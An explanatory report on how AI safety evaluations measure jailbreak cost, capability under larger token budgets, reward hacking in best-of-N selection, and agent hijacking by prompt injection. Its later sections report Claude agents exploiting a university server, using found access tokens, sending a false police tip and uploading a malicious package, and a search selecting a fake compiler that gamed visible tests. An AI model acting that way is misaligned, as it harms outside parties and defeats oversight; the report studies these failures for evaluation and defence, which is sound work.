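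The expert mostly narrowed the attacks to techniques that tend to work. Random and expert-chosen attacks did best against the same models in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the expert seems to have exploited known weaknesses more efficiently rather than found new ones. The prices are useful for comparing models, but an attacker starting from nothing would pay more, because the prices exclude the expert's pay and the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit.

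### Why $14,000 is a floor

If a search finds no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations, the rule of three implies that at most about one in 333 works, so an attacker should expect to test at least 333. FAR.AI used this kind of reasoning to reach its figure of over $14,000.

The figure is a limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If one combination in 333 works, an attacker has about a 10% chance of finding one that works in the first 35 tries. The figure is also the same wherever the search found nothing, including in Grok's and Gemini's biology results, because it reflects how far FAR.AI searched. It therefore can't show whether Claude is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

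The test also left out every attack that adapts to the target's replies. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says on The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. The omission matters especially for Claude. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes.

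Judge errors probably made FAR.AI's counts too low as well. In a check against human labels, the automated judges missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of other replies. At these error rates, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the 75% threshold.

In biology the judges missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so even a perfect attack would score only about 67%. This may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini. It can't be the whole explanation, because ten of the expert's combinations passed the threshold for biology on the older Grok 4.3. It also doesn't explain the results for Claude and GPT, because people who read 200 replies from earlier versions of those models found no successful jailbreaks.

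### Hours of expert time

The UK's AI Security Institute measures attack effort by how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes to break and the second more than seven hours. Davies, who leads the institute's red team (staff who simulate attacks), attributes the increase more to developers' targeted investment, such as in separate filters around the model, than to the models' rising intelligence.

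The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. That ratio seems to be based on the same two models, and the team broke the first one so quickly because it already knew of a public attack that worked on it. The time needed also depends heavily on the request. On one model, the team needed about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

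More recent figures are also in hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

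FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5, and none of its 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak. At $200 an hour, six hours of a specialist's time would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,200. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the institute's test, so the two tests may not have been run against the same ones. Still, the comparison suggests that a skilled person who adapts their attacks can cost much less than a large random search.

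Six hours understates the effort required, however. Davies's team has been breaking leading models for two years, and someone without that experience would need longer. The team also has automated tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes its members using a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a model that had refused them. Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". Because the experts and their tools keep improving, a model that takes seven hours to break this year may be considerably more robust than one that took seven hours last year.

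### Unlimited attackers or priced ones?

Nasr and colleagues bypassed all 12 of the defences they attacked, but they put no limit on the attacker's computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have budgets and weigh costs against gains, so a defence can succeed by making attacks too expensive.

One argument for assuming an attacker with an unlimited budget is that nobody can measure the lowest cost of breaking a system. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on that cost, because someone may later find a cheaper attack. Ciphers have the same problem, but specialists have spent decades publicly attacking the best of them, while jailbreak researchers have had only a few years and their targets change every few months.

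The cost of finding a jailbreak also matters less once people share it. If one person spends $14,200 to find a jailbreak and a thousand others use it, the average cost is about $14 per person. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so anyone who found it online could use it without paying for the search.

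A test against an unlimited attacker may give every model the same result. Davies's team has broken every model it has tried, so a yes-or-no test would treat the model that took ten minutes to break and the one that took seven hours as equally unsafe. The second model's developer would get no credit for making the attack about 40 times slower, and nobody could tell which safeguards had helped.

The right measure of robustness depends partly on whether attackers have to search for a jailbreak more than once. A company that runs its own model can block a jailbreak after learning of it, which forces attackers to search again, so the resources each search takes matter. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so a jailbreak that works on it will keep working. Assuming an attacker with unlimited resources is a better standard for open-weight models, and for any system where a single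 success could do irreversible harm.

The cost of an attack is hard to interpret without a threat model. Needing $14,000 would deter most curious teenagers, but not a government. Forkast reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000.

Attackers can also choose which model to attack. If any of the four models FAR.AI tested could give the help they want, the relevant price is Grok's $58, however well Claude and GPT are defended. Expensive safeguards on one model therefore mainly prevent misuse of capabilities that its weaker rivals lack.

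### Why a price needs a date

Attacks tend to become less expensive as attackers automate skilled work. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A tester who estimates an attack's cost from the hours a person needs would have to recalculate once a program can do the same work.

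Defences change as well. In August 2026, F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last, much as FAR.AI had. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* now rank a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, third. F5 sells security products and its method differs from FAR.AI's, but the jump is large enough that the $58 price may no longer hold for Grok's latest version.

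The effort needed to jailbreak a model can change within weeks. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and the model returned on 1 July after Anthropic had dealt with the problem. FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July. If FAR.AI had run the same test in early June, the model would have had the same name but different safeguards.

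## How does a system's own search and computing budget change its score?

The tester limits the system's budget as well as the attacker's. In a test of a dangerous skill such as hacking, a tight token limit can make an AI agent look less dangerous than it is. The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers can also change its score on a test of refusals, though less predictably.

An agent can use extra tokens for serial or parallel search. In serial search, it makes one long run in which it tries something, reads the result, fixes its mistakes and continues. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long run the scaffold replaces older parts of the record with a summary. In parallel search, the agent makes several attempts, or proposes several plans, from the same starting point, and a selector (which may be a program, a second model or a person) chooses one.

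Whether many short runs work better than one long run depends on why short runs fail. Suppose an agent solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, so that 25 short runs use as many tokens as one long run. As with repeated attacks, the benefit of extra runs depends on how the chance of success varies across tasks. If each task has a 5% chance of being solved per run, the 25 short runs will solve about 72% of the tasks. If the unsolved tasks need more than 2 million tokens, the short runs will still solve only 5%.

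### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the broadest comparison. It covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though no single benchmark included all 12. The main experiment ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside security. For hacking, the paper reuses AISI's earlier results on a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text, and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

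The token caps ranged from 5 million to 30 million per run in the main experiment, and were 50 million and 100 million for the two hacking benchmarks. In the main experiment, the scaffold summarised the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, and a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. A run ended early if another model judged three consecutive submissions to be equivalent. Each model ran ten times on every task. In five runs it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

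For each run, McFadyen and colleagues noted how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. The score at a budget of t tokens is then

S(t) = runs with a correct answer within t tokens ÷ all runs

Like ASR@N, this score can't fall as the budget grows. The table compares the score at the largest budget with the score at the highest budget that published evaluations usually allow. The last column shows the result when the researchers split the largest budget into ten shorter runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded.

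| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (points) | One long run → ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% → 60.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% → 65.3% |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% → 72.0% |
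| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% → 70.1% |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% → 78.4% |

The gains in the first two rows varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens instead, and reports that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is the real exception, since its score hardly changed even at 600 times the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model giving medical advice has no such check.

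Hacking gives an agent plenty of ways to check. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the success rates of all ten models tested were still rising at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues judged this by the growth rate over the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the cap = [S(cap) − S(cap ÷ 2)] ÷ log₁₀ 2

A curve counted as still rising if it was gaining at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stalled, apparently because the task was too hard for it. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the steps. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the testing company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

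Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Being able to resubmit answers raised the success rate there by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. Such feedback is a fair assumption for hacking, where an attacker can tell whether an attempt worked, but not for research on open questions. The scoring also gave the runs without feedback some help, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

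Dividing the budget among several runs helped least on the three benchmarks where an agent has to build on its earlier steps. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs beat one only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens. The large gain on HealthBench is doubtful. A language model gives each reply a score of up to 1, and in more than a third of the cases checked, its score differed by at least 0.2 from the consensus of two stronger judges. A task counted as solved if any run scored above 0.38, so ten runs gave the judge more chances than one run did to pass a reply by mistake. This weakens McFadyen and colleagues' argument that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions equally often. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable because the judge there wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

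### Why a low score can't rule out a capability

Like an attack success rate, a capability score at one budget is only a lower limit. To conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability, an evaluator needs an upper limit, and a run that stopped because it ran out of tokens doesn't provide one. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds at 5% of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens and might succeed at 30% with 50 million. The model could fall below a developer's threshold for extra safeguards at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one.

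The error from testing at a small token budget can grow as models improve. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so a model that climbs from 5% to 30% gains about 5.4 points per doubling. An older model that also scored 5% at 2 million tokens but gained only one point per doubling would reach just under 10% at 50 million. The 2-million-token score would therefore understate the older model's success rate at 50 million tokens by about 5 points and the newer model's by 25.

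McFadyen and colleagues found this pattern on some benchmarks. Once a model had begun to solve tasks, extra tokens helped newer models more than older ones on the capture-the-flag tasks, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but release date made little difference on the other three benchmarks where they made this comparison. Most of the newer models' advantage came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Token savings were less regular, appearing on four of the six benchmarks.

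A token cap lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 2 million, every model would therefore have scored zero for full completion, regardless of skill.

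The same effect distorts estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the most capable models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours.

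A small budget is sometimes enough to reveal a capability. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest capture-the-flag tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. The tasks were too easy to show how much more these models could do. David Slater of the security company Armadin describes a similar problem in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. He says his company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and he wants new benchmarks to measure how much effort or money an attack takes.

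At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. These prices don't support choosing a small test budget on the ground that few attackers would pay for a large one. Testing costs more because evaluators have to repeat the runs over many tasks and models, while an attacker may need only one success.

A score curve that has levelled off as the budget grows is better evidence of a limit on what a system can do than a low score is, but it applies only to the scaffold that produced it. McFadyen and colleagues used one deliberately simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. Readers often can't tell where on the curve a published score lies. The researchers reviewed 61 sources of benchmark results and methods, and 42 of them gave no token limit.

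### One plan out of fifty

With a bigger budget an agent can also consider more plans, and the selector then affects safety as much as the model does. Suppose an agent writes 50 plans for a task, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being unsafe, perhaps because it bypasses a restriction. A selector whose choice has nothing to do with safety leaves the risk at 0.5%. But if unsafe plans always score higher, because the restriction was in the way, the selector will pick an unsafe plan whenever there is one:

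1 − (1 − 0.005)^50 ≈ 22%

The model is the same in both cases, and a benchmark that looked at one plan per task would report 0.5% for both.

Screening the plans first can lower the risk, but how much depends on how the selector chooses among the plans that remain. If a screen removes 80% of unsafe plans and no safe ones, and the selector then chooses at random, the risk falls to about 0.1%. If the selector still prefers any unsafe plan that gets through, the risk is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^50, or about 4.9%. That is much lower than the 22% without a screen, but almost ten times the 0.5% risk of taking a single unscreened plan. To bring the risk back to 0.5%, the screen could miss only about one unsafe plan in 50, or about one in N for N plans when failures are rare.

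One model's plans for the same task tend to resemble each other, which makes the selector matter less. If all 50 plans are unsafe for one task in 200, and all are safe for the other 199, the risk of choosing an unsafe plan is 0.5% under any selector that has to choose one. A screen could still help if the agent is allowed to reject all the plans and ask its user what to do.

### Does selection reward cheating?

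Best-of-N selection means choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates. Its known weakness is that the score only approximates what people want. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the problem as a threshold beyond which stronger selection, such as a larger N, keeps raising the score while true quality falls. More elaborate methods often have the same weakness. According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), most search algorithms aim to maximise a given score without allowing for errors in it.

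*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a search program selected the worse candidate for this reason. The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a simple file reader to an operating system. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. One task was to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run. During the search, the agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also wrote a fake compiler that looked up the answers to the visible tests in a table. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search program selected it.

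In *SpecBench*, more search didn't reliably close the gap between results on visible and hidden tests, and in several settings the gap widened. Better visible tests helped only sometimes. Adding tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. Deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from programs whose parts didn't work together, a failure that an honest but weak programmer would also produce. "Reward hacking", Zhao and colleagues' term for the whole gap, is therefore too broad.

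Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, found no increase in cheating when an agent proposed four or eight actions at every step of a task and a stronger model chose one. With eight proposals and the better of two selectors, the smaller agent passed 207 of 356 attempts at command-line tasks, up from 169 without selection. A judge with access to the full record of each run checked every passing attempt and found cheating in 4 of 430 without selection (0.9%) and 13 of 1,870 with it (0.7%).

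These numbers are small, but they rule out a selector that always favours shortcuts. Choosing among eight proposals, such a selector would have raised a rate of 0.9% to about 7%, but the observed rate was 0.4%. The most likely reason for the difference from the compiler case is that the search program in *SpecBench* compared test scores, while the selectors here read the proposed actions and had instructions to look for genuine progress. Even so, in one attempt the selector repeatedly chose actions that led the agent to download the benchmark's own solution.

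Even selection by a numerical grade doesn't always encourage cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly rewrote an agent's scaffold and used a grade to select among the versions. Later versions cheated less on a separate set of programming tasks, although the experiment can't show which changes were responsible. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates reward hacking but may be too cautious in practice. Together, the experiments suggest that the 22% in the example is a worst case, which a selector approaches only if its score favours unsafe plans.

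### Does more reasoning make a model safer?

A model can also spend extra tokens on reasoning before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks. The models reasoned for longer but were not trained against the attacks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while text in the prompt tried to make it answer 42. For any fixed strength of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. Instructions hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

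When the requests were for harmful help, though, an attack program with up to 25 tries usually succeeded within a few, no matter how long the model reasoned. The program often removed the malicious purpose from a request and asked for information that also has innocent uses. Answering the reworded request may not have broken OpenAI's policy, so Zaremba and colleagues blame unclear rules more than weak resistance.

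In the same study, 40 people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successes, so the differences are imprecise. The extra reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, but someone who makes 100 attempts at the highest level would still have about a 99% chance of succeeding.

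Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models. They cut the reasoning off at a fixed length or added the word "Wait" to prolong it. As QwQ-32B's reasoning increased from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, as in OpenAI's study.

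Wu and colleagues mainly criticize OpenAI's result for assuming that the attacker can't see the reasoning. Every token of visible reasoning is another chance to reveal something harmful, so the risk builds up as it does over repeated attacks. If the chance is 0.01% per token, the total risk is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When the researchers scored the reasoning itself, one model's resistance to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. How much this matters depends on the threat. Visible reasoning that contains a password has leaked it, but an agent does no harm by writing down an injected instruction if it then ignores it.

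Newer results on refusals conflict with earlier ones. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used requests whose harmful aim becomes clear only when the model combines several pieces of information. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b responded safely to 72% of them at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. Reasoning should help in such a test because the model has to work out what the request is for. Turning reasoning on also made Grok 4.1 Fast much harder to break in Cisco's multi-turn test.

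*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found much less benefit on ordinary prompts. It compared 32 replies with reasoning and 32 without for each prompt, on four open models. Reasoning changed the majority decision to answer or refuse on at most 30% of the prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless ones. With reasoning, three models tended to answer more of both, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. A simple classifier could usually predict the decision from the model's internal state at the first token of reasoning, which suggests that the rest of the reasoning seldom changed it.

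Differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps most when a model is already robust, because the attacks then resemble material the model learned to handle in training. If so, more reasoning would widen the gap between well-protected and poorly protected models, and a comparison at low effort would understate the gap at higher effort.

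An attacker may also be able to make a model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this to o1-mini, which made it easier to attack, although o1-preview mostly resisted the prompt. A score measured at high reasoning effort doesn't apply to a conversation in which an attacker has reduced the model's reasoning. The provider can at least monitor for this, because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

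## What does a model's score say about a deployed agent?

Most of the tests described so far examine a model, sometimes inside a simple scaffold, but people use products built around models. A customer-service agent may combine a model with a system message, a filter, access to order records and permission to issue refunds. Two companies can build such agents on the same model, so the same benchmark score applies to both, but one agent may refund anyone who asks while the other passes every large refund to staff.

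Each part that a company adds can make the system safer or less safe than the model the benchmark tested:

| Part of the system | How it can reduce harm | How it can increase harm |
|---|---|---|
| System message | Sets limits on the agent's job | Pushes the agent to finish every task, or leaves out a needed prohibition |
| Input and output filters | Stop requests and replies that the model would let through | Block so much ordinary work that the operator switches them off |
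| Tools | Let the agent check facts before it acts | Turn a mistake into an action on someone else's computer |
| Permissions | Require a person's approval for risky actions | Give a single wrong action access to payments or private files |
| Memory | Connects repeated attempts by the same person | Keeps a hostile instruction for later conversations |
| Other agents | Review work before it takes effect | Pass on false or hostile instructions |
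| Updates | Close known weaknesses | Change behaviour that nobody has retested |

### Four levels of evidence

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the problem as a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed system, and M is the model's weights. S is the scaffolding, which here includes the system message, memory, tools and user interface. C is the context, meaning who uses the system, for what, and under whose supervision. A test of M alone can determine B only if S and C stay fixed or make no difference to B.

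Their example is a system that advises doctors. One version passes each question straight to the model. Another makes the model ask about the patient's history, current drugs and allergies before it recommends anything. If a doctor asks about a drug interaction, the first version answers immediately and the second asks for more information, although both use the same model weights.

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort evidence into four levels:

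- Model-level evidence concerns what training put into the model.
- Response-level evidence concerns replies to fixed inputs, which is what most static benchmarks collect.
- Interaction-level evidence concerns whole conversations, including whether the model asks about unclear requests and remembers what the user told it.
- Deployment-level evidence concerns the system at work, with its policies, its supervisors and the people who answer for the results.

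For the refund agent, a refusal benchmark gives response-level evidence, and a simulated conversation with a pushy customer gives interaction-level evidence. Only the refunds the agent issues under the company's approval rules give deployment-level evidence.

Two trained coders rated 16 current benchmarks on eight properties of interaction. A property scored 0 if the benchmark ignored it, 1 if it covered it partly and 2 if it measured it explicitly. The coders agreed on 120 of 128 ratings. None of the benchmarks measured whether a reply helps the user check it. τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under a company's rules, scored 1 on the user's control over how the model works, and the other 15 benchmarks scored 0.

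Benchmarks built from real conversations did not necessarily test conversation. WildBench draws on more than a million logged chats but scores only the final reply. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people talk to models and vote on the answers, but it did not receive the credit that Chatbot Arena received for three of four properties.

The audit shows less about safety testing than its title suggests. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose the benchmarks themselves, and several of the 16 measure general knowledge or reasoning. They included no prompt-injection benchmark, and none of their eight properties measures how much damage an agent does.

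### The same model under different instructions

Their second study held the model and the questions fixed and changed only the system message. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system messages, which gave 180 transcripts. One message added no special instructions. The other three told the model to ask for missing information first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer.

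Two coders rated the transcripts without knowing which message the model had received. These are the average ratings, from 0 to 2, for how well the replies helped users to check them, on the 12 questions that left out important information:

| Model | No special instructions | Ask first | Plan first | Support checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
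| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The instruction to support checking raised Claude's rating to the maximum on all 12 questions. It did not change GPT-4o's rating, and Llama's average rating fell from 1.25 to 0.50. Each average comes from only 12 replies, so Llama's fall could be due to chance (p = 0.063 for the differences among its four conditions).

The study's finding of no effect for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, is also uncertain, because it may depend on the exact wording or setting. The paper illustrates the four instructions with sample conversations that were not part of the blinded study. In one, GPT-4o responds to the instruction to support checking by giving its confidence, its assumptions and several ways to verify the answer.

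These ratings measure helpfulness to a careful user, not harm, but the defence experiments in *The Attacker Moves Second* show a similar pattern for attacks. Spotlighting, which marks off untrusted text in the prompt, seemed to help GPT-5 Mini resist the search attack but did almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro. How much a scaffold helps depends on the model inside it, so a developer can't measure the benefit on one model and add it to another model's score.

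A model's score is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the safety of a system built around it. Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose that evidence from one level sets an upper bound for claims about the levels above it, which would mean a deployed system is at best as good as its model. Their own result for Claude contradicts this, because a different system message raised its rating almost fivefold. More usefully, they propose that developers publish the scaffold and the context next to each score, and write "not measured" where they have no evidence.

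### Refusing in words and refraining from action

A chatbot does harm mainly through what it writes, which a judge can read in full. An agent also sends messages, changes files and runs programs. It may refuse to explain how to delete a company's records, then delete some during a long task because they were in the way. Or it may write an alarming plan and never carry it out. A judge has to read the record of the agent's actions to tell whether it did harm.

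An agent can take harmful actions without being given a harmful request. In simulated deployments, Anthropic researchers found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Testing a model on a list of forbidden requests might never elicit any of these actions.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites and servers, some of them run by US government agencies.

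In the most widely reported case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the vague task of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the police's tip form to report having seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

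A judge who saw only the tip's text would probably pass it, because honest witnesses write similar tips. The tip was harmful because it was false and the model sent it to a real police force.

In the other cases, models worked around obstacles. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in a script on the university's server and ran commands there. Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens, which work like passwords, in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server directly. On another project, it used a token from a state agency's dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. Some models used link-shortening services to get around limits on their own tool for fetching web pages.

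Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The police tip doesn't fit that description, since nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, without intending to mislead anyone. If so, a test for deceptive intent would have missed the tip too.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing old transcripts. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests in which the models should have had no internet access, and Anthropic later extended it to other runs with internet access. It discovered the police tip on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it. Rijo notes that Anthropic does not say how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs included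 such behaviour. The cases therefore show that the behaviour occurs, but they don't provide a failure rate to compare with a benchmark score.

A fixed set of text prompts could have shown whether Haiku would write a false police tip when asked, but not that it would send one unasked. A fixed set of agent tasks could have revealed the unasked tip if it had included a copy of the police website and a judge that read the model's actions. A static test could also have included a broken research tool next to a badly secured server, but somebody would have had to think of both situations beforehand.

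An earlier and more serious group of incidents shows how much the choice of situation matters. In September, Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

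Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release tests. None of them included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs.

Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The comparison is rough because the six runs involved three different models, but it suggests that the behaviour was rare overall because the situation was rare, and that it was common once a model was in that situation. A few runs of an exercise that recreated the situation would have exposed the problem, even though thousands more of the usual exercises might not have.

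The new exercise is itself a static test that Anthropic can run on later models. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs. That figure is hard to interpret because both models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

### Hijacking an agent

No one was attacking the models in these incidents. But agents also read emails, files and web pages written by strangers, who can hide instructions in them. This is called prompt injection, and when it gets an agent to carry out the attacker's task, researchers call it agent hijacking.

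The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured this in January 2025. The results are in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute used AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Each test gives the agent an ordinary user task and hides an attacker's task in the material the agent must read. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

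The model was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Specialists from the institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks, and tried them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81%, an increase that can't come from tailoring the attack to each held-back task. The attacks also worked in the other three simulations, so an attacker may not need to know much about the particular product.

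The institute also repeated attacks for five of the attacker's tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If attacks had been equally likely to succeed in every case, the second figure would have been close to 100%, so in some cases nearly every attempt must have failed.

The average also hides differences in harm. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to download and run a malicious program. The program task had a high success rate, and it lets an attacker launch many other attacks. Stealing and deleting a user's largest files succeeded less often but would be disastrous. The damage also depends on the agent's permissions, which a real company would set differently from those in AgentDojo. For example, an agent without permission to run programs can't run a malicious one, even if a web page easily misleads it.

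Companies can add defences against hijacking, but many of these defences have failed against attackers who adapt to them. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences they tested, with attack success rates above 50%.

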